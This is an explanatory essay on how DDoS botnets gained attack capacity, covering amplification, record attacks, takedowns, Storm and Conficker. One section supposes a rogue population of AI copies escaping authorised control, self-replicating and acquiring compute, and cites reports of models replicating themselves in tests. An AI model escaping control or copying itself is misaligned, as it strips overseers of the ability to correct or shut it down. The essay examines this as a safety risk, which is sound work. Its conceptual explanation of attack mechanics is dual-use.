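# How botnets gained attack capacity as the device base grew, and whether a suppressed rogue AI population would do the same

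## What is a botnet, and what limits the attacks it can launch?

A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that obey a remote operator. Each machine is called a bot, and its owner usually doesn't know it has been hijacked, because a hijacked camera or router keeps working. Operators use botnets for several kinds of crime, most visibly the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target until it stops working for its users. Defenders have fought botnets for more than twenty years and have dismantled many, but over the same period the largest attacks have grown from gigabits to more than 30 terabits per second. Operators presumably caused some of that growth themselves, but some may have required no effort from them, because other people kept connecting more machines to faster lines. Separating these two causes requires knowing what determines an attack's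 size.

### From infection to flood

Infection starts with a weakness, sometimes a very crude one, that lets a stranger run a program on somebody else's machine. CNews' *Эксперты StormWall обнаружили в России первые DDoS-атаки с участием ботнета Kairos* (2026) describes a botnet, Kairos, that infects Linux devices whose owners have left Telnet, an old protocol for remote login, open to the internet with an empty administrator password. The malicious program then contacts a command server, through which the operator sends orders to the bots, and waits for instructions.

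An order can consist of just a target's address, a type of traffic and a duration. In the simplest flood, every bot then sends meaningless packets (the small units in which networks carry data) to that address as fast as its line allows. An online shop might have a connection of 1 gigabit per second. One home router uploading 10 megabits per second would fill a hundredth of that connection, too little for the shop to notice. Three hundred such routers would send three times what the connection can carry, and most of the customers' packets would be lost. When the time runs out, the bots stop sending until the next order.

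Large botnets launch attacks constantly. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to a single botnet, Aisuru. Most of the devices in Aisuru and three other botnets in the case were video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers, the kind of hardware that the Mirai botnet made notorious in 2016.

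DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, let paying users launch attacks from a website without a botnet of their own. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* links the spread of these services to that low barrier to entry. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) mentions subscriptions, free trials and preconfigured control panels.

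### Direct floods and reflected ones

The bots that flooded the shop sent their traffic directly to the target. In a reflection and amplification attack, the attacker instead sends small queries to open third-party servers, forging the victim's address as the sender's, and the servers send their larger replies to the victim. CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks* explains that this is possible because UDP, one of the internet's basic transport protocols, does not check whether a sender's address is genuine.

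Amplification increases the volume of an attack, whereas reflection alone only hides the attacker and changes where the traffic comes from. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines the amplification factor as the bytes of content in the reply divided by the bytes of content in the query. APNIC's *UDP-based amplification* (2022) notes that the higher the factor, the fewer resources the attacker needs. CISA lists factors of 28 to 54 for DNS (the system that translates website names into addresses), 556.9 for the protocol that sets computer clocks, and 10,000 to 51,000 for Memcached, a program that websites use to hold data in memory. At a factor of 50, a bot with 10 megabits per second of upload can direct roughly 500 megabits per second at the victim, if it finds enough open servers with enough capacity.

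Reflection attacks do not require a botnet. Menscher (2020), in *Exponential growth in DDoS attack volumes*, describes a September 2017 attack on Google that reached 2.5 terabits per second. The attacker used several networks to send 167 million forged packets per second to 180,000 exposed servers. These figures work out to about 1,900 bytes of reply per forged packet and about 14 megabits per second from each server. Menscher does not mention a botnet behind the attack. A very large attack therefore does not necessarily indicate a very large botnet, so botnet growth cannot be inferred from a list of record attacks alone.

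Direct and reflected attacks are clearly both in heavy use, but the present balance between them is unclear. Help Net Security reports that Netscout, a network-monitoring company, counted 64.4% of the attacks it observed in the first half of 2026 as direct, the third half-year in a row in which that share rose. Cloudflare (2026), which filters traffic for more than 20% of the web, announced the opposite shift over the same months, from botnet floods to reflection. Its figures support this only in part. DNS floods rose from 25.7% of the network-layer attacks it stopped in the first quarter to 40.0% in the second. But Cloudflare defines a DNS flood as a direct attack, in which bots send queries straight to the victim's name servers until the servers can't answer anyone else. A 580% rise in attacks through exposed directory servers is better evidence, because those attacks are reflected. The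 Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) also reports a 215% rise in DNS amplification for the third quarter.

### Bits, packets and requests

An attack works by exhausting a resource, and the kind of traffic the attacker sends determines which one. Menscher reduces the dozens of named attack techniques to three measures.

Bits per second exhaust network links. A link carries a fixed amount of data and drops whatever exceeds it.

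Too many packets per second exhaust network equipment. A router has to read each packet's address and choose its exit, whatever the packet's size, so attackers overload routers with small packets. Ignoring overheads, a 1-gigabit-per-second line can carry about 83,000 1,500-byte packets each second, or nearly two million 64-byte packets. Help Net Security reports that firewalls can run out of resources well before the line is full, and that attacks of billions of packets per second have overwhelmed individual router components, cutting off customers who were not targets.

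Too many requests per second exhaust an application server. A request for a web page takes few bytes to send but may make the server search a database and build the page. An attacker can therefore take an online shop offline with traffic that uses very little of its bandwidth.

An attack's size in terabits per second is thus not a general measure of its harm. Cloudflare found that 96.62% of network-layer attacks in the first half of 2026 stayed under 500 megabits per second, and it considers 100 megabits per second enough to overwhelm a server or website. The number of bits a bot can send per second depends mostly on its upload speed, while the number of packets or requests depends more on its processor, so a decade of improvements in broadband and chips would not raise all three measures equally.

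### The capacity formula

Attack capacity is the traffic a botnet can deliver at one moment, in any of these units. For a direct flood it is a product of three factors:

**attack capacity = infected devices × share that answer the order × traffic each delivers**

Monrose (2007), in *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?*, distinguishes a botnet's footprint, the overall size of the infected population, from its live population, the bots present in the command channel at the same time. Only live bots can carry out an order, because the others are switched off, disconnected or unable to reach the command server. A botnet with a large footprint can therefore be weaker than a smaller one whose bots stay online.

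In a hypothetical botnet of 100,000 infected devices, 40% respond to the operator and each of those delivers 5 megabits per second. The operator then has 40,000 live bots and an attack capacity of 200 gigabits per second. Doubling any one factor doubles the result. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because traffic can jam in the networks along the way and an operator who rents out bots may split them among several customers. In a reflected attack, open servers multiply the traffic each bot sends by the amplification factor, up to the limit of what the servers can carry.

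An attack's size does not reveal whether it came from many bots or from high bandwidth per bot. The same 200 gigabits per second could come from 40,000 bots at 5 megabits each or from 400 bots at 500 megabits each. The second case is plausible, since Salvador reported in *Bigger and badder* (2024) that attackers were moving from household gadgets to virtual machines, which are computers rented from a cloud provider. Attackers can pay for these with stolen card details and need far fewer of them for a large attack. The machines are not infected in the usual sense, but they count as bots in the formula.

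### Where the infected devices come from

The device base, meaning all machines connected to the internet, secure or not, limits how many devices can be infected. The vulnerable pool, the part of the device base that known methods of infection can reach, sets a tighter limit. The infected population is part of the vulnerable pool, and the live bots are part of the infected population. To continue the invented example, a device base of one billion might contain a vulnerable pool of two million, of which the operator holds 100,000, with 40,000 live at a given moment.

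These sets need not grow together. If manufacturers sell another billion devices and secure them all, the device base grows but the vulnerable pool does not. The pool can also grow without any new sales. The Justice Department alleges that two botnets, Kimwolf and Jackskid, infected devices that are traditionally "firewalled" from the rest of the internet. Those devices were already in the device base, and a new way of reaching them added them to the vulnerable pool. Growth in the number of devices therefore explains botnet growth only if the additional devices were insecure in a way operators already knew how to exploit.

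### Growth under suppression

Eradicating a threat means reducing it to zero, while suppressing it means holding it at a tolerated level. Defenders have at most suppressed botnets as a whole. Their main legal tool is the takedown, in which authorities seize or disable a botnet's servers and domains, usually under a court order. In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, Jackskid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. In the formula, a takedown mainly reduces the share of bots that answer the order, because bots that cannot reach a command server do nothing. Seizing a server does not repair the infected cameras and routers, and Netscout's figures for the first half of 2026 already include large attacks by successors of these botnets.

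Filtering is also difficult. Hardik Modi of Netscout says coarse network controls are not enough, partly because residential proxies have spread. These services route customers' traffic through household connections, sometimes without the household's knowledge.

However, "a tolerated level" can refer to either the number of bots or the traffic they can deliver. If defenders hold a botnet at 100,000 devices for ten years, its attack capacity may still multiply. Passive growth is capacity gained because the environment improves while the operator's methods and effort stay the same, and active growth is capacity gained through new methods or more effort by the operator. If an operator's code and working hours were frozen today, any capacity added over the next five years would be passive growth.

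A botnet's capacity can grow without any work by its operator. If the owners of the 40,000 live bots buy better broadband and each bot's speed rises from 5 to 20 megabits per second, capacity rises from 200 to 800 gigabits per second. Better processors can have a similar effect. Kairos opens up to 128 simultaneous connections to a target for every processor core, according to StormWall's own description in CNews, so a device with four cores can open up to 512 and one with sixteen up to 2,048. StormWall sells protection against such attacks. Once someone has written that scaling into the program, devices with more cores add more connections without further programming.

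Growth is also passive when **the same method finds more machines**, but only while the operator keeps recruiting, because owners replace, update or throw out infected devices. Suppose his automatic scanning infects 2,000 devices a day and an infection lasts 50 days on average. The botnet then settles at 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 devices. If the vulnerable pool doubles and the same scanning infects 4,000 a day, the botnet climbs towards 200,000 and its capacity doubles, with no extra effort from the operator. If he stops recruiting, the botnet loses nearly all its devices within months, however large the pool has become. Faster internet connections would still increase the capacity of the remaining bots during that time, but a larger pool would not.

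In the remaining case, **a new method is needed**. Manufacturers may have fixed the old weakness, or the new devices may sit behind a firewall. Capacity then rises only if someone finds another way to infect devices or another way to use the existing bots. This counts as active growth even if a boom in device sales made the search worthwhile.

Real episodes often mix these cases, and because the factors multiply, their separate gains do not add up to the total growth. If a new method triples the number of infected devices while line speeds double, capacity rises sixfold, a gain of 500%. The method alone would have added 200%, and the faster lines alone 100%. The logarithms of the growth factors do add up, and on that measure the method accounts for about 61% of the growth and the faster lines for 39%. Dividing the growth this way is a convention, though a reasonable one, and it assumes that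 the method and the line speeds changed independently, which they may not have.

### Rogue AI populations

A similar question arises for a rogue AI population, meaning copies of an AI system that run outside anyone's authorised control and obtain their own computing resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such a population could sustain itself and outlast the task the first copy was deployed to do. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of self-replication; by May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models had replicated themselves in tests. If such a population escaped, it may be impossible to eradicate. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that shutting down a dangerous system able to copy itself and acquire computing power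 could be extraordinarily difficult, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers it unlikely that anyone would replace all the affected infrastructure, the surest remedy, short of a near-existential disaster. Defenders might then have to settle for suppressing the population, and the safety of doing so would depend on whether a fixed number of copies becomes more dangerous over time. There is some reason to think it would. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) offer what they call a toy theory, in which a population of collaborating agents shrinks if it is below a critical size and takes off if it is above it. They note that gains in capability may lower that critical size. Hardware improves every year, and developers keep publishing better open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. If a suppressed population could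 use both as easily as a hijacked router uses a faster line, a number of copies that was safe to tolerate one year could be enough for takeoff the next.

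## How fast have the largest attacks grown?

The largest DDoS attack that any company has publicly reported reached 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps) in November 2025. The largest known attack of 2013 reached 309 gigabits per second (Gbps), about a hundredth of that. Attack size grew by an average of about 47% a year between the two, but most of the increase came in two jumps, with seven years of slow growth between them.

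The table combines figures from several companies. The 2016, 2017 and 2020 figures come from ITPro's *Google blocked record-breaking 2.5Tbps DDoS attack in 2017*, and the 2013 and 2024 figures come from Salvador. The 2025 figures come from a threat brief, Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), and Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. The table starts in 2013 because Salvador gives no earlier sizes in bits and says only that the largest attacks of the early 2010s were on the gigabit scale.

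| Date of attack | Peak | Who measured it | Source of the traffic | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 309 Gbps | not named | not given | Salvador |
| 2016 | 623 Gbps | not named | hijacked devices (Mirai) | ITPro |
| September 2017, disclosed 2020 | 2.5 Tbps | Google | reflection off 180,000 servers | ITPro |
| 2020 | 2.3 Tbps | Amazon | not given | ITPro |
| September 2024 | 3.8 Tbps | Cloudflare | not given | Salvador |
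| October 2024 | 4.2 Tbps | Cloudflare | not given | Salvador |
| October 2024 | 5.6 Tbps | Cloudflare | not given | Salvador |
| May 2025 | 6.35 Tbps | not named | hijacked devices (Aisuru) | Cloudflare |
| October 2025 | 29.7 Tbps | Cloudflare | hijacked home devices and cloud machines (Aisuru) | Cloudflare |
| November 2025 | 31.4 Tbps | Cloudflare | hijacked devices (Aisuru and Kimwolf) | Cloudflare |

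Amazon presented the 2020 attack in the table as a record that summer, but Google disclosed later that year that it had absorbed a larger one in 2017. The operators of Aisuru broke the record repeatedly between May and October 2025, and the table lists only the first and last of those records.

### Dating the latest records

Press reports disagree about when the 31.4 Tbps attack happened, but November 2025 is the better date. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) and Paganini (2026), in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, both give November. That fits Cloudflare's fourth-quarter report, which names no month but places the attack "just weeks" before a campaign that began on 19 December and whose largest flood peaked at 24 Tbps. Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps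 attack* dates the attack to 19 December and quotes a Cloudflare statement that made it part of that campaign.

Cloudflare has also given three dates for the 29.7 Tbps attack. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, counted it in the quarter that ended on 30 September. The later brief gives the date as 7 October in one passage and 31 October in another. October is more likely, and a difference of a few weeks would hardly change the growth rates.

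No company seems to have reported a larger attack since. Cloudflare announced no new size record for the first half of 2026 or for the third quarter. In a press release, 中华网's *海外CDN服务商Yewsafe发布《2026年Q1全球DDoS攻击态势报告》* (2026), Yewsafe, which sells DDoS filtering, claims that an attack reached 18.4 Tbps in March 2026. That would be well below the record, and the claim is hard to trust because Yewsafe counts 947 attacks above 1 Tbps that quarter in one passage and 347 in another, and gives three different packet rates for the March attack.

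### Growth over different periods

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage always takes the same time to double. The doubling time over any period is:

**doubling time = length of the period × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)**

From September 2024 to November 2025, the record rose by a factor of 8.3 (31.4 ÷ 3.8), equivalent to doubling about every 4.6 months (14 × ln 2 ÷ ln 8.3). The 2013 attack is dated only by year, so the rows that start there are approximate.

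| Period | Record at start and end | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to September 2017 | 309 Gbps to 2.5 Tbps | 8.1 | 16 months |
| September 2017 to September 2024 | 2.5 to 3.8 Tbps | 1.5 | 11.6 years |
| September 2024 to November 2025 | 3.8 to 31.4 Tbps | 8.3 | 4.6 months |
| November 2025 to September 2026 | 31.4 Tbps throughout | 1.0 | no growth |
| 2013 to November 2025 | 309 Gbps to 31.4 Tbps | 102 | 22 months |

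The record also jumped during the period in the first row, quadrupling between Mirai's attack in 2016 and the attack on Google a year later. On a logarithmic scale, the year between those attacks and the fourteen months from September 2024 together account for about three quarters of the growth since 2013.

The doubling time of the largest attacks has ranged from under five months to more than eleven years, so their growth has not been a smooth exponential. Salvador nevertheless concluded in 2024 that attack sizes were growing exponentially rather than closer to linearly, citing a 20-fold rise in bits per second between 2013 and 2024 (18-fold on his own endpoints). An exponential curve through those endpoints rises 30% a year. It gives 680 Gbps for 2016, close to Mirai's 623, but only 0.9 Tbps for 2017, when the real figure was 2.5. A straight line between the same endpoints gives a much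 closer 2.2 Tbps for 2017, but its 1.8 Tbps for 2016 is far too high. The data available in 2024 were too irregular to favour either curve.

The exponential failed as a forecast within about a year. It predicted a record of roughly 7.5 Tbps for November 2025, less than a quarter of the actual 31.4 Tbps, and would not have reached that level until 2031.

The series is so uneven that growth figures depend heavily on the start and end points. Cloudflare's brief gives the rise from 4.2 Tbps in October 2024 to 29.7 Tbps a year later as 707%, but the increase is 607%, because the later figure is 707% of the earlier one. Salvador also lists the larger 5.6 Tbps attack under October 2024, and the increase from that figure is 430%.

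Growth in the slow period also depends on which attacks mark its start and end. From 2017 to the 3.8 Tbps attack in September 2024, the record grew 1.5-fold. If the period ends with the 5.6 Tbps attack a month later, growth was 2.2-fold. If it starts with Mirai in 2016, the record grew sixfold by September 2024, or about 25% a year. The final jump is still large when measured from the 5.6 Tbps attack, with the record rising more than fivefold in thirteen months.

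The suddenness of that jump matters more than its size to the question of passive growth. Households upgrade their broadband and buy new devices gradually. They were presumably doing so from 2017 to 2024, when the record grew slowly, and it's hard to believe that their purchases multiplied it by eight in the following fourteen months. More probably, operators found a new method or a way into devices they hadn't been able to reach before. An operator might also have had the capacity for some time before aiming all of it at one target, because a record shows only the capacity used in an attack, which can be less than the operator had.

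### Reflection attacks between 2017 and 2020

Growth in the slow period was slow partly because the period starts from an exceptional attack. The 2017 flood against Google was the culmination of a six-month campaign and was four times the size of Mirai's attack the year before. The attacker produced it by reflecting traffic off servers, including directory and DNS servers. Menscher, the Google engineer who disclosed the attack, saw it as showing what a well-resourced attacker can achieve. According to ITPro, he also wrote that it led to "reduced confidence in the extrapolation" of the growth trend.

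Without it, growth in the largest botnet attacks looks steadier. They went from 623 Gbps in 2016 to 6.35 Tbps in May 2025, a tenfold rise at about 30% a year, and then grew fivefold in six months. The series is incomplete because Salvador does not identify the traffic behind the three 2024 attacks. It still suggests that botnets were growing through the slow years, from a much lower starting point than the 2017 record, and that the abrupt change came in 2025.

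Salvador counts the abuse of Memcached servers in 2018 among the decade's significant attacks. CISA's range for Memcached starts at an amplification factor of 10,000, at which 100 Mbps of forged queries could in principle draw 1 Tbps of replies. Ten home routers uploading 10 Mbps each could send those queries, whereas a direct flood of the same size would take 100,000 of them. The attacker's own bandwidth therefore hardly matters, and the limit becomes the number of exposed servers and the speed of their connections. Those limits mattered in practice. Menscher described 2.5 Tbps as the highest bandwidth anyone had reported by 2020, so no publicly reported Memcached attack had exceeded it by then.

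### Packets and requests

The record packet rate also jumped in 2025. In Salvador's series, it rose from 230 million packets per second in 2015 to 2.1 billion in 2024, about 28% a year. Akamai, another company that filters attacks, reported 809 million in 2020, close to that trend. In 2025, Yoachimik and Pacheco reported 14.1 billion, nearly seven times the 2024 figure.

Attacks measured in requests per second grew differently. Google's series peaked at 6 million in 2020, and Cloudflare reported 17.2 million in August 2021 and 71 million in February 2023. In August 2023, Google blocked an attack of 398 million. The largest attack Google had recorded the year before peaked at 46 million (Kiner and April, 2023, *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date*).

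They attribute the new peak to a technique called Rapid Reset. It exploits HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web pages that lets a single connection carry many requests at once. The attacker sends requests and immediately cancels them, so he can send more while the server is still processing the cancelled ones. The near-ninefold rise in a year came from a new technique, so it is active growth, and a clearer case of it than anything in the table of attacks measured in bits.

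Defenders could also partly reverse the growth in request floods. Google and other companies distributed patches against Rapid Reset. When the operators of Aisuru and Kimwolf attacked Cloudflare in December 2025, weeks after the bandwidth record, their largest flood reached 205 million requests per second, about half the 2023 peak. The patches may not fully explain the lower figure. Software makers can close a flaw in a protocol, but nobody is going to slow down household broadband to weaken botnets.

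### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Cloudflare ends the report on its 31.4 Tbps record by suggesting that organisations with their own filtering equipment re-evaluate their strategy. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the company's descriptions of the attack, though not to think the measurement false. Cloudflare's annual threat report (2026) calls 31.4 Tbps a "baseline", although the very large attacks of the December campaign averaged 4 Tbps by the company's own count.

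Each company also sees only the traffic that reaches its own network, and it chooses what to disclose. Google did not disclose the 2017 attack for three years, so public lists of records were wrong during that time. Other companies may never have disclosed larger attacks. The table's figures are therefore minimums, and some of the jumps could reflect a decision to publish rather than growth in attacks.

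Combining data from different companies creates further problems. Salvador used Google's series up to 2022 and Cloudflare's figures for 2023 and 2024, so his series leaves out the attack of 398 million requests per second that Google recorded in 2023. It shows a 70-fold rise from 2014 to its final figure of 201 million. Including the attack Google recorded would have nearly doubled that growth. The 201 million figure is also uncertain, because Salvador dates it to September 2024 but Cloudflare gives the same figure for the third quarter of 2023.

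The 2025 jump appears within a single company's figures. Cloudflare's largest attack reached 2.6 Tbps in the third quarter of 2023, and its record rose to 3.8 Tbps by September 2024 and 31.4 Tbps fourteen months later. Cloudflare's network may itself have grown and attracted different targets over that period. The jump also has some support from outside Cloudflare. Techzine reports that Microsoft blamed Aisuru for an attack of 15.72 Tbps. That attack was about four times the size of Cloudflare's September 2024 record.

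A record can also rise because there are more attacks. Suppose that doubling the size threshold halves the number of attacks above it. The largest attack in a year then tends to grow in proportion to the number of attacks, even if the mix of attack sizes stays the same. Cloudflare blocked 47.1 million attacks in 2025, 2.2 times as many as in 2024. Under this assumption, the extra attacks would explain a record about 2.2 times as large, well short of the eightfold rise. This is only a rough check, because real attack sizes may not follow that pattern.

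The peak is an awkward measure because it depends on the interval over which a company averages the traffic. An attack that sends 30 Tbps for ten seconds and then nothing for fifty averages 5 Tbps over the minute. The November 2025 attack lasted 35 seconds. If it had stayed at its peak throughout, it would have delivered about 137 terabytes, roughly 0.05% of the network-layer attack traffic that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2026.

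Most attacks are far smaller than the records. In that same quarter, 98% of network-layer attacks stayed under 1 Gbps. They may also come from different machines. Hijacked home devices played a large part in the 2025 records, but cloud companies such as DigitalOcean and Microsoft topped Cloudflare's late-2025 ranking of the networks that attacks of all sizes came from. Cloudflare interprets this as a strong link between high-volume attacks and virtual machines that anyone can set up quickly. A study of only the record attacks could easily miss the role of rented servers.

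### Direct floods or reflection in 2026?

Cloudflare announced that attackers were moving towards reflection in the first half of 2026, but Netscout found that they were moving towards direct floods. This disagreement is more basic than one about the size of the largest attack.

The two companies don't count the same things. Netscout recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide in those six months, according to Help Net Security. Cloudflare counted 23.2 million on its own network, excluding attacks made of web requests. One network can't have received two and a half times the world's attacks, so either the companies define an attack differently or Netscout's worldwide figure covers only part of the world's traffic. Salvador concedes that the boundaries of a single attack are "surprisingly blurry". A flood that pauses and resumes five times can be counted as one attack or six. Shares calculated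 from such counts can move in opposite directions even if neither company made a mistake.

Cloudflare's next report removed much of the support for its claim of a return to reflection. The best evidence had been a nearly sevenfold rise in attacks through exposed directory servers, but in the third quarter these fell by 99.5%, to 0.05% of network-layer attacks. Cloudflare describes this as a switch to other protocols and points to DNS amplification, but that made up only 3.43% of attacks even after more than tripling. A broader group of UDP floods, which Cloudflare describes as raw packets sent at the target, rose from 14% to 31%.

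Traffic volumes also support Netscout's account of 2026. In August 2026 Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it attributed to variants of Mirai, whose bots flood their targets directly. That was about a fifth of all the network-layer attack traffic it blocked that quarter. Netscout's account is the better supported, though not by a wide margin, given how quickly attackers took up and dropped the directory servers. If it is right, most recent attack traffic comes straight from machines that attackers control, and it can grow only if they control more machines or each machine sends more traffic.

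## What happened to PC botnets as home computers and broadband improved?

In August 1999, attackers flooded a computer at the University of Minnesota and left its network unusable for more than two days. Dittrich (1999), in *The DoS Project's "trinoo" distributed denial of service attack tool*, counted at least 227 hijacked machines in the attack. The machines ran trinoo, an early program for directing a flood from many computers. A few hundred machines were enough partly because 114 of them were at sites on Internet2, a high-speed network for universities. A university machine sending 10 megabits per second could match about 300 home computers on dial-up modems, which uploaded roughly 34 kilobits per second at best.

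Other counts of the same campaign are higher. Microsoft's *Distributed Denial of Service Attacks* gives more than 1,000 machines "at different times", and USENIX's *Anatomy of Setting up a DoS Network* gives 2,200, used against Minnesota and several other sites. These totals probably cover more days and targets. According to GIAC, defenders contacted the systems sending the traffic, and the attacker brought in new ones, so a total for the whole campaign would exceed the number flooding Minnesota at any moment.

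The attackers mainly wanted machines running Linux or Solaris, an operating system for servers and workstations. They scanned large blocks of internet addresses for known flaws and used scripts to install trinoo wherever they got in. Log files in their directory listed about 52,000 potential victims, according to USENIX. Redmondmag's *CERT Reports New DDoS Tool* (2000) described another program of this kind in May 2000. By then, attackers had already crippled Yahoo and E*Trade, and someone had written a version of trinoo for Windows, which made ordinary PCs usable as bots.

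### Home computers become useful bots

Broadband increased botnets' attack capacity without extra work by their operators, because each hijacked home computer could send more traffic and was online for longer. A PC that dials in for two hours a day can respond to commands about 8% of the time, whereas one with a permanent connection can respond whenever it is switched on.

Permanent connections also exposed PCs to infection around the clock. Windows ran services that accepted connections from unknown computers, and flaws in those services let worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, break in without the owner doing anything. One worm, Slammer, infected 75,000 computers in ten minutes, according to Schneier (2007) in *The Storm Worm*. Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008), in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, report that the common bots of the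 period spread through similar flaws. Writing Windows malware took work, but once it existed, it could recruit any unprotected PC that a household connected.

### How large was Storm?

Storm, a botnet of Windows PCs that appeared around the start of 2007, spread differently, through emails that relied on recipients to open an attachment or follow a link. Its operators sent them with subject lines such as "230 dead as storm batters Europe". They used the bots for spam and DDoS attacks. The bots found their command servers through a peer-to-peer network, in which machines pass information among themselves, so defenders had no single server to switch off.

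Estimates of Storm's size differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Schneier had seen figures from 1 million to 50 million. Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks told eWeek in October 2007 that the true number was between 250,000 and 1 million. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues then showed in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* that one day's data from early 2008 could support three very different estimates.

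| Estimate | Basis of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 million | infections worldwide, method not given | Schneier |
| 250,000–1 million | all bots | SecureWorks, in eWeek |
| over 900,000 | identifiers on the peer-to-peer network in a day | Kanich and colleagues |
| over 300,000 | IP addresses in a day | Kanich and colleagues |
| under 40,000 | active bots in a day | Kanich and colleagues |
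| 5,000–40,000 | bots online at the same time | Holz and colleagues |

Some of the disagreement came from the difference between a botnet's footprint and its live population, but much of it came from miscounting. Until October 2007, Storm shared its peer-to-peer network with ordinary file-sharing programs, and Stewart suspected that some researchers had counted every machine on it. In a one-day sample from that shared network, Kanich and colleagues found Storm on only 35% of the machines. Internet providers also reassign IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections, so one PC can appear under several. Other researchers and saboteurs had added false entries.

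The lower figures for Storm make it look much less exceptional. Dark Reading's *What makes three of today's largest botnets tick, what they're after* put Rbot, an older botnet run through central chat servers, at 40,000 active members a day and called it unlikely ever to reach Storm's size. By Kanich and colleagues' count of Storm, Rbot had already reached that size.

Microsoft added Storm to a removal tool that Windows downloads with its automatic updates. By late September 2007 the tool had cleaned just under 250,000 PCs, and an outside researcher reported a drop of almost 20% in Storm's capacity for DDoS attacks, according to The Register (2007). The following April, the email-security company MessageLabs put Storm at 5% of its original size and suggested that removal tools might be responsible. IT Pro's *The Storm winds down, but new malware on the up* gives the earlier estimate as two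 million computers, and if that was too high, the real decline was smaller. Months after the clean-up began, Holz and colleagues saw the number of bots online jump following a wave of Christmas and New Year emails, before it settled at 15,000 to 30,000. The automatic clean-up weakened Storm, but for a time its operators could replace the PCs they lost by sending new emails.

### Conficker

Conficker is better evidence of what happens to a PC botnet over time, because researchers tracked it for years after its operators had lost control of it. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 23 October 2008, and Conficker, a worm that exploited the flaw, appeared four weeks later. It scanned the internet for vulnerable PCs, infected them and used them to scan for more. It could infect a PC this way only if the PC lacked the patch and no firewall blocked uninvited connections to it.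 *Conficker Working Group* (The Rendon Group, 2011) cites one security firm's estimate that about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

In late December the author released a second version that could reach PCs the original could not, because it also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. It switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which might otherwise have removed it.

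Each day, every infected PC generated the same list of 250 internet domains and tried to contact them for orders. The worm's author needed to register only one, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the domains in advance. The group directed many of them to a sinkhole, a server that records which machines make contact but gives them no orders.

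The botnet's author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 domains a day, across more than 100 country codes and other domain endings, and let infected PCs update one another directly. Mistakes by the defenders allowed him to move nearly a million machines to the new version. In April 2009 those machines downloaded a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. But the defenders kept most of the botnet out of his reach, and he eventually abandoned it.

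Nobody knows how large Conficker was at its peak. The Rendon Group cites one estimate of 15 million machines. Other researchers thought this was too high, but nearly all of them put the number above five million.

### Six years of measured decline

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly the infections disappeared in 62 countries. For each country, they divided the average number of distinct IP addresses seen per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. They used hourly counts to avoid counting the same PC under several addresses. These counts miss PCs that were switched off, but a consistent undercount does not distort the rate of decline.

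The worm kept copying itself long after the working group had cut off the operators, and the number of infected PCs in the typical country didn't peak until around the end of 2010. The researchers think the growth stopped because the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. This passive growth gave the operators almost no attack capacity, because few of the infected PCs could receive orders.

After the peak, infections fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. For the median country:

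**infections = peak × e^(−0.009 × weeks since the peak)**

That is a fall of 37% a year, or a halving about every 18 months. The rate ranged from about 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, about 17% of the peak would have remained when the data ended. Asghari and colleagues reported that nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected, and DomainTools still saw more than 700,000 infected addresses almost seven years after the worm's release.

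Several governments and industry groups ran national campaigns to speed up the cleanup of infected computers. In Germany, for example, a national centre identified infected customers, notified them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect from such campaigns on the growth, peak or decline of Conficker. The difference in decline between countries with and without campaigns was not statistically significant (p = 0.54).

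So few countries ran campaigns that the result can't rule out a modest benefit. Staff in Germany also said that much of the country's work on Conficker came before its centre opened. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer received commands. Asghari and colleagues argue that this would have been a mistake, because an infected PC was likely to be open to other malware too. They found that about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a botnet that was still dangerous, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6% when they compared addresses day by day.

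The condition of a country's PCs mattered more. Countries where more people used Windows XP and Vista, the main vulnerable systems, had higher infection peaks. Among users of those systems, the peak was about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in those with low rates, after allowing for differences in technological development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared Microsoft would disable their software. This is a correlation between countries, but it fits the way the worm spread.

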